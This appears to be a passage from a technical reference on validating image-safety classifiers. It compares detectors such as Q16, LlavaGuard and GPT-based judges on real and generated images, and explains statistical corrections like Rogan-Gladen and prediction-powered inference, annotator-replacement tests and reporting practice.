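On sexual images, NSFW_Detector scored about 0.10 lower on the generated pictures than on the real ones, while MultiHeaded scored about 0.12 higher. These opposite changes are good evidence that the source of the training images matters, because both classifiers should have done worse on the generated pictures if those were simply harder to judge.

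However, whether an image is a photograph or generated doesn't fully explain the loss of agreement. Q16 was trained on photographs, yet it did better on generated images in four of its nine categories. For shocking content, its F1 rose from 0.630 to 0.836. GPT-4V had almost the same overall F1 on both sources, 0.712 and 0.707, but its F1 fell from 0.556 to 0.254 on hateful content and rose from 0.605 to 0.909 on political content. These swings suggest that the same keywords returned different content from the two sources. The comparison therefore mixes style with content, which is why Qu and colleagues' experiment with repainted photographs is useful despite its small size.

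Artistic styles and grid layouts also seem to cause some of the classifiers' errors on generated images. Three classifiers often missed nudity in an artistic style but rarely missed realistic nudity. They also had trouble with grids of several small pictures, a common layout on Lexica.

Most classifiers were also less confident about generated images, which made their verdicts easier to overturn. Qu and colleagues tested this by making changes too small to notice but designed to reverse a correct verdict. On average across the kinds of change they tried, the five conventional classifiers kept the right verdict on 30% to 51% of the real images and 29% to 44% of the generated ones. Unfamiliarity can't be the only reason, because MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and still kept the right verdict on only 41% of them, compared with 51% of the real ones.

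PerspectiveVision was trained on both sources to try to fix these weaknesses. Its F1 of 0.844 on the held-out UnsafeBench images is well above GPT-4V's 0.717, but the same three people labelled its training and test images, so it could learn their standard. The outside collections are a fairer comparison, and there its average was only 0.006 higher than GPT-4V's. The gain was larger on the collection of generated images, where PerspectiveVision reached 0.675 and GPT-4V 0.577. The linear probe also beat GPT-4V on that collection, with 0.654, which suggests that the generated training images helped. But the learned prompts had the same training images and reached only 0.500, so how a developer uses the images also matters.

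PerspectiveVision is also much less likely to misclassify altered images. It still classified 95% of altered UnsafeBench images correctly, compared with 67% to 73% for LLaVA without the extra training.

### A new kind of harm

A classifier can recognise everything in a picture and still pass it because nothing in its training marks that content as harmful. Adversarial Nibbler, the public challenge that supplied the DIVE images, produced many pictures that are difficult in this way. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran seven image classifiers on the submissions and counted a picture as flagged if any classifier gave a probability of harm above 50%. Together, the classifiers still missed 14% of the pictures that people considered unsafe. Quaye and colleagues suggest that these pictures may differ too much from the training images, or that the harm may be too subtle,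 but their data can't separate the two explanations. The image generators also had some safety filtering, so the easiest cases may never have reached the classifiers.

The harmful combinations in TwoHamsters are even harder for existing filters to catch. Zhang and colleagues tested six filters on images of these combinations generated by FLUX.1. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught none of them, a detector for sexual content caught 0.6%, MultiHeaded 21%, PerspectiveVision 25%, LlavaGuard 47%, and Q16 53%. Stable Diffusion's filter probably failed because the individual objects in these images are harmless by design and unlikely to match its list of sensitive concepts.

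The filters' accuracy and precision imply that none of them wrongly flagged more than about 1% of the safe pictures, so Q16 did not reach 53% by flagging everything. But it may have reacted to one suspicious-looking object rather than to the combination. The size of the test set suggests that the safe pictures came from 500 prompts for harmless combinations, not from the prompts that show only one object of a harmful pair. Running Q16 on those single-object pictures would show which it responds to.

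One text filter caught far more of the harmful prompts (83%), but by the same calculation it also flagged about 35% of the safe ones. Combining it with Q16 raised recall to 92% without changing the number of false alarms.

FVH-Bench covers a different gap, images that help someone do harm. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results on its 500 harmful and 200 harmless images when the detector received each image without its prompt.

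| Detector | Recall | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, condition by condition | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, condition by condition | 90.8% | 0% |

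ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at nearly the same rate, so it didn't distinguish between them at its chosen threshold. Most of the other dedicated detectors flagged very few images of either type. Their low rates are consistent with classifiers that detect disturbing content, which these images don't contain.

The last four rows use general-purpose models that Zhu and colleagues did not train for the task. With the general policy, the model received a text covering all ten risk areas in the benchmark and answered one question about whether the image was unsafe. GPT-5.4 still missed 37% of the harmful images, so mentioning a harm in the policy doesn't ensure that a model will detect it.

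Zhu and colleagues' condition-by-condition method lists five ways in which an image can support harm, such as serving as false evidence. For each one, the model checks whether the image has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the visual presentation supports it. It also checks for context that makes the image harmless, such as a warning. An image counts as unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one of the five ways and no such context applies. The method raised recall by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 31 for Qwen3-VL, at an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one.

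Neither model's weights changed, so both could already extract much of the information they needed from the images, but the general question did not elicit it. This problem is much easier to fix than an encoder that leaves the information out.

The method may do less well on other kinds of harm. Its five functions are the same five that Zhu and colleagues used to construct the benchmark, so it had a description of exactly what to look for. GPT-5.4 also helped write the benchmark's prompts, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement because Qwen3-VL had a similar gain. The method raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless images, but with so few images, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, a platform that screens a million harmless images a day would wrongly flag 15,000 of them.

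### A new standard

Sometimes the images are familiar but the right answers have changed, because a different audience is judging them or the operator has a new policy. If a classifier perfectly reproduced the old panel's mean ratings, its correlation with a new panel would equal the correlation between the two panels, which might be only 0.6. To check whether a changed standard explains low agreement on unfamiliar images, researchers can have people rate those images by the old standard as well. If the classifier's ratings closely match these, it recognises the content and only needs a new standard.

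Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ProGuard, a vision-language model, on about 87,000 text and image samples, including some images from the LlavaGuard dataset. Other models relabelled the samples using ProGuard's own harm categories. The larger version of ProGuard chose the right category for 76% of held-out unsafe images labelled this way, but for only 30% of LlavaGuard test images under LlavaGuard's categories.

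Two general-purpose models did better with LlavaGuard's categories than with ProGuard's, so LlavaGuard's are not simply harder to apply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49% on LlavaGuard's categories and 31% on ProGuard's, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 43% and 33%. ProGuard seems to have learned a particular way of dividing harm into categories, even though it received the list of categories with every image and its training had shuffled and shortened the list to stop it from memorising one version.

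Two groups of people can largely agree about one kind of harm and disagree sharply about another. In Adversarial Nibbler, participants marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five professional raters applied that label to 769. Participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters applied that label to only 3. Quaye and colleagues attribute the disagreement about stereotypes and bias to people's different backgrounds and experiences. Participants also earned points for finding harmful pictures, which may have made them quicker to report bias. Either way, a classifier trained on the raters' labels could agree well with the participants about sexually explicit pictures but hardly at all about stereotypes.

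Standards also change over time, as Zhang and colleagues note about offensive combinations. A classifier could therefore come to agree less with people on the same images it did well on a year earlier.

There is some evidence that a classifier can adopt a new standard without relearning how to process images. Wang and colleagues froze the main model in SafeAtlas Guard, a family of classifiers trained on SafeAtlas-VL, and trained small heads to reproduce the verdicts of three other safety classifiers that often disagree. With the largest version, the heads matched those verdicts in 81% to 90% of cases. One underlying model therefore contained enough information for three different standards. But the heads were trained on a very large number of labelled examples, all of which included a user's request or a model's response, so this may not work as well for images alone.

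### When familiar results do carry over

Despite these causes, a model's results on familiar data can still help predict its results on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on both kinds of data, including everyday objects, satellite images and photographs of wildlife. When each model is plotted with familiar accuracy on one axis and unfamiliar accuracy on the other, the points usually lie close to a line. This was true across different model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

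Accuracy can fall on unfamiliar images even when the models lie on a perfect line. For example, models that score 90%, 80% and 70% on familiar images could score 65%, 55% and 45% on unfamiliar ones. The finding therefore supports choosing the classifier that does best on familiar images, but not expecting it to score as well on unfamiliar ones. The line also describes differences between models, whereas the correlations with human ratings in the rest of this reference describe differences between images. MCCU-ViT's drop from 0.83 to 0.49 is compatible with the finding.

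Results for image-safety classifiers partly follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues tested 13 multimodal safety models on two outside sets of images, HarmImageTest and the LlavaGuard test set. The correlation between the two sets, calculated from the models' F1 scores, is 0.97, but it drops to 0.76 without two models that did very badly on both. That is still fairly strong, so a classifier that does well on one outside set will probably do reasonably well on another of the same general kind.

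LlavaGuard's scores show the advantage of familiar images. It had the highest F1 of the 13 models on its own test set, 75.6 out of 100, but on HarmImageTest it scored 65.7 and four models did better.

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar images was less closely related to accuracy on unfamiliar ones for some artificially corrupted images and for slides of human tissue. Later work also found models that don't follow the usual relation. Most classifiers learn only what separates the classes, so they can rely on shortcuts, which are features that separate the classes in familiar images but may not in unfamiliar ones. A generative classifier learns what whole images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested such classifiers on two object-recognition benchmarks, one with 17 classes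 of animals and one with 30 broader classes. They were more accurate on unfamiliar images than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar images, especially on the 30-class benchmark. This advantage may not extend to image safety, because whether a picture is harmful may depend on a small detail that hardly affects its overall appearance.

Classifiers that do better on familiar images do not always do better on unfamiliar ones. Of the four classifiers that Qu and colleagues compared, the best on familiar images was the worst on the outside collections. Moving from the smallest version of SafeAtlas Guard to the middle one raised F1 from 50 to 77 on held-out images from its own dataset, but by only one or two points on HarmImageTest and the LlavaGuard test set.

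SafeAtlas Guard is nevertheless one of the better examples of transfer, meaning that performance carries over to data from elsewhere. Its largest version averaged an F1 of 79.7 on seven outside tests involving images, compared with 75.6 for the best competing model. Wang and colleagues did not train on those benchmarks' training sets, but they used validation data from two of the benchmarks, which account for four of the seven tests, to decide how to map three AI judges' labels onto five risk levels. Where a benchmark had validation data, they also used it to set the threshold for that benchmark. An operator would have to label some of the platform's own images to get the same benefit.

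Five of the seven tests also involve more than an image or come from benchmarks built around conversations. SafeAtlas Guard did well but did not lead on the two sets used in the correlation above. It scored 68.4 on HarmImageTest, compared with 69.6 for ProGuard, and trailed LlavaGuard by about four points on the LlavaGuard test set.

The evidence that ProGuard transfers to unfamiliar images is weaker. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, ProGuard scored an F1 of 74 on the LlavaGuard test set, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, but some of its training images came from the same dataset. They tested whether ProGuard could recognise new kinds of harm by removing half the categories from the list and asking whether each unsafe image fitted any that remained. On this test, ProGuard's F1 on LlavaGuard images was 67, compared with 57 for GPT-4o-mini and 19 for Gemini.

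This result may be weaker than it sounds, because if about half the images belonged to the removed categories, a model that always answered "none of these" would also get an F1 of 67. The harms were also not new to ProGuard, whose training included the same broad types of content and often removed categories in the same way. The test therefore measures how well a model detects that a list is incomplete more than how well it recognises an unfamiliar harm. When ProGuard had to name the missing category, its answers on LlavaGuard images scored only 6 out of 100 for similarity to the correct name.

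### What makes transfer likely

Agreement is more likely to transfer to unfamiliar images when the training data include images on which the shortcut fails. In the example with injuries and red, suppose the developer replaces a fifth of the training photographs with paintings and black-and-white photographs like those in the unfamiliar set. A least-squares fit then gives red about half the weight of injury. The correlation on the unfamiliar images rises from 0.57 to 0.72. On the familiar images it falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87, so a developer who checked only those images might reject the better classifier.

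Variety in the training data may partly explain SafeAtlas Guard's results. Wang and colleagues drew on web images from several languages and on pictures from seven generators, and performance kept improving as they used more of the data. They also compared training on five levels of risk with training on safe/unsafe labels, and the graded labels brought the largest improvement. Both results are averages over eleven tests, four of which contain only text, so they don't show how much either change helps with images alone.

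When the training images don't cover a kind of harm, the FVH-Bench results support using a model that can already interpret the picture and giving it a description that breaks the harm into conditions it can check. When the standard changes, the developer needs to give the classifier the new policy or collect new labels.

A classifier's success on one kind of unfamiliar image is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. PerspectiveVision did well on the five outside collections, but they contain mostly nudity, violence, self-harm and other content that its training had covered. It missed three-quarters of the harmful images in TwoHamsters, which contains a kind of harm that its training had not covered.

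## Deciding what the classifier may be used for

A classifier can agree with people on one set of images and not on another, so it makes more sense to approve it for a particular use on particular kinds of images than to call it valid in general. For example, an operator might let it sort a moderator's queue but not block images.

| Use | Evidence needed | What a good correlation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
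| Ranking images | Rank correlation on images from the same source, within each kind of harm and among the highest scores | Whether the classifier orders the worst images correctly or only separates safe from unsafe |
| Estimating the share of unsafe images | Recall and false-alarm rate on those images, or human ratings of a random sample of them | Whether the classifier flags too many images or too few |
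| Comparing generators | Recall and false-alarm rate for each generator separately | Whether the classifier misses more of one generator's unsafe images than another's |
| Blocking images | Errors at the chosen threshold, on natural traffic that people have labelled under the operator's policy | How many unsafe images get through and how many safe ones the classifier blocks |

Ranking images is the use closest to what a correlation measures, but the overall correlation can still mislead because it covers all the images, while a moderator with time for 100 a day needs the riskiest 100. The researcher can count how many of the 100 images that people rated riskiest are also in the classifier's top 100.

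When a classifier is used to block images, the proportion of images that are unsafe matters as much as the classifier itself. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of safe images. In a test set that is half unsafe, 95% of the images it blocks are unsafe. On a site that receives a million images a day, 1% of them unsafe, it blocks 9,000 unsafe images and 49,500 safe ones, so only 15% of the blocked images are unsafe.

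### A choice among three classifiers

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, researchers needed a classifier to count the unsafe images among 82,880 pictures from seven generators. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science or related fields independently labelled 400 randomly chosen pictures as safe or unsafe. They agreed well (kappa 0.786) and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers chose OpenAI's Moderation API, which matched these consensus labels on 89.2% of the pictures, compared with 73.5% for a classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion and 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's own filter.

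This is good evidence that the Moderation API was the best of the three for this collection. With 400 pictures, its 89.2% accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way, much less than its lead of nearly 16 points. It is weaker evidence that the API flags the right share of pictures as unsafe, because the paper doesn't report how many of the API's roughly 43 errors were missed unsafe pictures and how many were false alarms. Suppose half of the 400 pictures were unsafe. The API would have flagged 39% of the 400 if all its errors were misses, and 61% if they were all false alarms.

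The study also doesn't show that the API works equally well on each generator's pictures. The 400 pictures average only about 57 per generator. If half of those were unsafe, a recall of 90% for one generator would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Differences in the API's recall between generators matter more when the generators' flag rates are close. On a set of 30 long prompts, the API flagged 61.3% of the images from the generator Janus Pro, 30.0% of those from TokenFlow and 28.0% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Ignoring false alarms, if Janus Pro and Stable Diffusion were equally unsafe, the API's recall on Stable Diffusion's images would have to be less than half its recall on Janus Pro's, which seems unlikely. But TokenFlow and Stable Diffusion could be equally unsafe if the API's recall were 90% on TokenFlow's images and 84% on Stable Diffusion's.

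Damaged pictures are a separate problem. On 50 prompts with complicated wording, 80% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures were garbled or only displayed text, compared with at most 4.5% for the five generators built on language models. The API labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures as safe. Those labels are usually correct, but they mean that a generator with 80% damaged pictures can't have a measured unsafe rate much above 20%, however harmful its intact pictures are. The paper gives this as a reason why Stable Diffusion looked safer. Correcting for the classifier's errors wouldn't help, so researchers should report the share of damaged pictures next to the unsafe rate.

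### Correcting a measured unsafe rate

Suppose 60% of a new generator's images are unsafe. The classifier's false-alarm rate is 5%, and its recall is 90% on familiar images but 70% on this generator's images. It therefore flags 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 44% of the generator's images.

If q is the share of images flagged, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the researcher can work back to the true share p:

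$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model grades other models' answers.

With the recall on familiar images, the formula gives 0.39 / 0.85, or about 46%. With the recall on the new generator's images, it gives 0.39 / 0.65, which is the correct 60%. So using the wrong recall removes hardly any of the error, and readers may trust the result more because it has been "corrected".

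The corrected rate is also less certain than the number of images suggests. If the classifier scores n images, and people have rated a separate sample with m_u unsafe and m_s safe images, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(p) = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_s} + p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_u}}{(r-f)^2}$$

Scoring more images shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 scored images and 200 rated ones (120 unsafe and 80 safe), the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of the 60% estimate. If the researcher reported the share of unsafe images in a random sample of 200, without using the classifier, the interval would extend only about 7 points. If the classifier's recall were 90%, its interval would shrink to about 5 points, and it would be worth using.

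Lee and colleagues derive when the correction beats using the same number of human ratings alone. If the classifier is equally accurate on safe and unsafe items, its accuracy has to be at least about 85%, and higher when unsafe items are rare or very common. They tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

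The formula also treats the human labels as the truth. The researcher has to choose the rule for labeling an image unsafe in advance, such as a panel mean above 3, and the result is the share of images that this panel would call unsafe under that rule.

### Prediction-powered inference

The same 200 ratings go further with a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The researcher draws a random sample from the images whose unsafe rate is in question, has people rate it, and uses it to measure how far off the classifier is:

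$$\hat{p} = q_{\text{all}} + (p_{\text{sample}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here q_all is the share of all images that the classifier flags, q_sample is the share of the sample that it flags, and p_sample is the share of the sample that people call unsafe. If the classifier flags 44% of all images and 45% of the sample, and people call 61% of the sample unsafe, the estimate is 44 + (61 − 45) = 60%.

The confidence interval is valid however bad the classifier is, and it gets narrower as the classifier gets better. But with a poor classifier, it can be wider than the interval from the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the classifier a weight λ:

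$$\hat{p} = p_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. The best weight follows from the data and is about 0.63 in this example.

| Method, with 200 rated images and 10,000 scored ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ± 6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ± 8.3 points |
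| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.9 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.2 points |

Without the classifier, the researcher would need about 335 rated images to match PPI++. The saving is useful, but people still have to rate images from every new source. The method also works for averages, so a researcher could use it to estimate the mean panel rating of a generator's images.

The rated images have to be a random sample of the current ones. Suppose the researcher reuses ratings from an earlier batch in which only 30% of images were unsafe. The classifier's recall (70%) and false-alarm rate (5%) haven't changed. The classifier's rate was 5.5 points too low in that batch, so the original method would now give 49.5% instead of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 60%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their preferred formula suits a source whose unsafe share changes while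 the classifier's error rates stay the same. With an unfamiliar generator, recall may have changed too, so a fresh random sample is safer.

### Comparing generators

Unequal recall can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose generator A supplied the training images, generator B is new, and the false-alarm rate is 5% for both.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 50% | 60% |
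| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Share flagged | 47.5% | 44% |
| Corrected with A's recall | 50% | 46% |
| Corrected with each generator's own recall | 50% | 60% |

B looks safer than A although it is less safe, and correcting both rates with A's recall slightly widens the false gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of such a reversal. Two language models judged the answers that Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. With separate error rates for each model, the intervals were about 100 points wide or more, because the judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ correctly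 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points.

Fiedler suggests checking Youden's J (recall minus false-alarm rate) for each model before comparing the models. In the example above, J is 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B. A clear difference in J is strong evidence against sharing error rates, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma and Qwen were practically tied. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

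Researchers who compare generators should therefore have people rate a sample of images from each one. Ten generators, with 200 images each and three raters per image, would require 6,000 ratings. If this is too expensive, researchers can limit their conclusions to differences between generators that are too large for any plausible difference in the classifier's recall to explain.

### Changing the filter

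An operator who finds that a filter misses too many unfamiliar images can use the scores differently, bring in human reviewers or retrain the classifier.

Recalibration adjusts each score to match how often images with that score are unsafe. If 60% of the new source's images with a score of 0.8 are unsafe, the operator maps 0.8 to 0.6. This takes perhaps a few hundred rated images, plus more to check the result. It makes the scores easier to interpret but usually doesn't change how the images rank.

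A new threshold is easy to set, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 70% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%. On the site with a million images a day, the filter would catch 1,500 more unsafe images and block 69,300 more safe ones. The operator would also need new error rates for any unsafe-image rates it publishes.

The operator can instead send images with middling scores, which the classifier is unsure about, to people. If these make up 3% of a million images a day and each takes 20 seconds, reviewing them takes about 167 hours a day, or 28 people working six hours each. The reviewers also have to look at disturbing material. They won't see harmful images that the classifier confidently scores as safe, which is a real danger when the kind of harm is new, so the operator should also send them a random sample of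 the low-scoring images.

Adding a second filter may do less than expected. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* applied a separate unsafe-image filter to the output of the generator Bagel, and the share of images that the Moderation API flagged as unsafe fell from 47.3% to 26.7% on one set of prompts. More than half of the images that the API flagged had passed the filter.

Retraining can fix errors that the other remedies leave in place, but it needs the most labelled images, and its benefit may be narrow. The same study retrained DE-FAKE, a detector of AI-generated images, on pictures from a single generator, Janus. It became nearly perfect on Janus pictures but did poorly on those from other generators. When the researchers trained it on all seven generators, its accuracy exceeded 90% on each. They could label the pictures without human raters because they knew which ones they had generated,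 whereas safety labels require people's judgments.

Retraining makes the new source familiar, so the developer should hold out some of its images for testing, grouped by prompt and concept, and keep at least one other source out of training entirely. If labels are scarce, the developer can use the cross-prediction method from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which uses the same labels to train a model and to correct its estimates. This method gave more precise results than setting some labels aside only for training. However, it estimates quantities such as an unsafe rate, so the developer would still need a separate test set before using the classifier as a filter.

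### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people rate the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' ratings. For graded ratings, the researcher measures closeness as the root-mean-square difference.

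Suppose three people rate an image 2, 3 and 5, and the model rates it 2. We set aside each person in turn and compare that person's distance from the other two with the model's distance from the same two. The model is closer than the third person (0.71 versus 2.55) but farther than the second (2.12 versus 1.58). It ties with the first person because both gave a 2, and a tie counts as a win for both.

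Let a be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and b the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a significance test shows that

$$a > b - \varepsilon$$

The margin ε makes the test easier for the model to pass, because the model is cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

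On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But results varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with shape. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for each domain, which for image safety would mean at least one for familiar images and one for each unfamiliar set. Zhang and colleagues, who use MCCU-ViT to evaluate generators on a large scale, could run such tests on it with three raters and 500 images per set.

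Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin, ε. The four models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3 and failed on almost every one with ε below 0.05. A model can also pass by giving the most common rating. When people rated the consistency of text summaries, 89% of their ratings were 5. Only Mistral passed on this question, and it also gave mostly 5s. Over all four questions, its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12. A classifier that calls everything safe could also pass on a sample of mostly safe images. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for such cases. They also warn that a model may pass because the human raters are poor, so researchers should always report how well the raters agree.

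Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, object that the test requires the same people to rate every item. Of the 20 datasets they studied, 11 don't meet this requirement, and neither do the DIVE images. Their alternative repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement among the three ratings before and after the replacement. The model passes if disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, rises by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of the models that were better than the human raters passed, as did fewer than 5% of the worse ones, a better trade-off than the original test achieved.

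Omar and colleagues also provide some evidence from real images. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on photographs of everyday objects with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the other 36 did. Across all the datasets, models passed in 35.3% of cases with the standard prompting method and 47.3% with each model's best method, but picking the best method gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

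The new test is more lenient where people disagree more. If human agreement is 0.8, it can drop by at most 0.02 when a model replaces one of the raters. For DIVE, where agreement is 0.24, the allowed drop is 0.076, nearly a third of the original agreement. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

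A model can also pass with the raters as a whole but fail within a demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Neither test can detect errors that a model shares with the people it is compared with.

Even a clear pass shows only that the model is about as good as one more rater. Replacing the whole panel requires stronger evidence, because averaging several people's ratings cancels much of their individual error, while a model's systematic errors remain however many images it rates.

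### What to report and when to validate again

A report on a validated classifier should include:

- the use, the image sources and the policy or rating question that the results cover
- the classifier's version, its prompt if it has one, the threshold, and how the researcher chose them
- how the researcher selected the images, which groups the split kept apart, and any known overlap with the training data
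- who rated the images, what they saw, how many rated each image, how reliable they were, and how the researcher combined their ratings
- Pearson and Spearman correlations with confidence intervals, and the spread of the ratings, for each set of images
- recall and false-alarm rate with confidence intervals, for each generator and kind of harm
- both raw and corrected unsafe rates, the correction method, and which images the error rates came from
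- the share of images that were damaged or that the classifier couldn't score
- the individual ratings and scores, without the images if those are too harmful to publish

If the error rates are high or differ between generators, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction method with the most favourable result.

The operator should validate the classifier again when a new generator or a new version appears, when the policy or audience changes, or when the provider updates the classifier. The operator should also do so when a new kind of harm appears, since Zhu and colleagues measured low recall on harmful diagrams and forms. Changes in how people use a familiar generator can matter too. Even after DE-FAKE was trained on images from all seven generators, more detailed prompts lowered its accuracy on TokenFlow's images from 93.4% to 79.9%.

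Some changes will have no obvious date, such as a gradual shift in what users upload or find offensive. To catch these, the operator can have people rate a small random sample of images every month, including ones the classifier passed. A sample of 200 would reveal a large change in the unsafe rate, but if only 1% of the site's images are unsafe, it would contain about two unsafe images. Measuring recall would then take a much larger sample, or a stratified one weighted to match the site's traffic.
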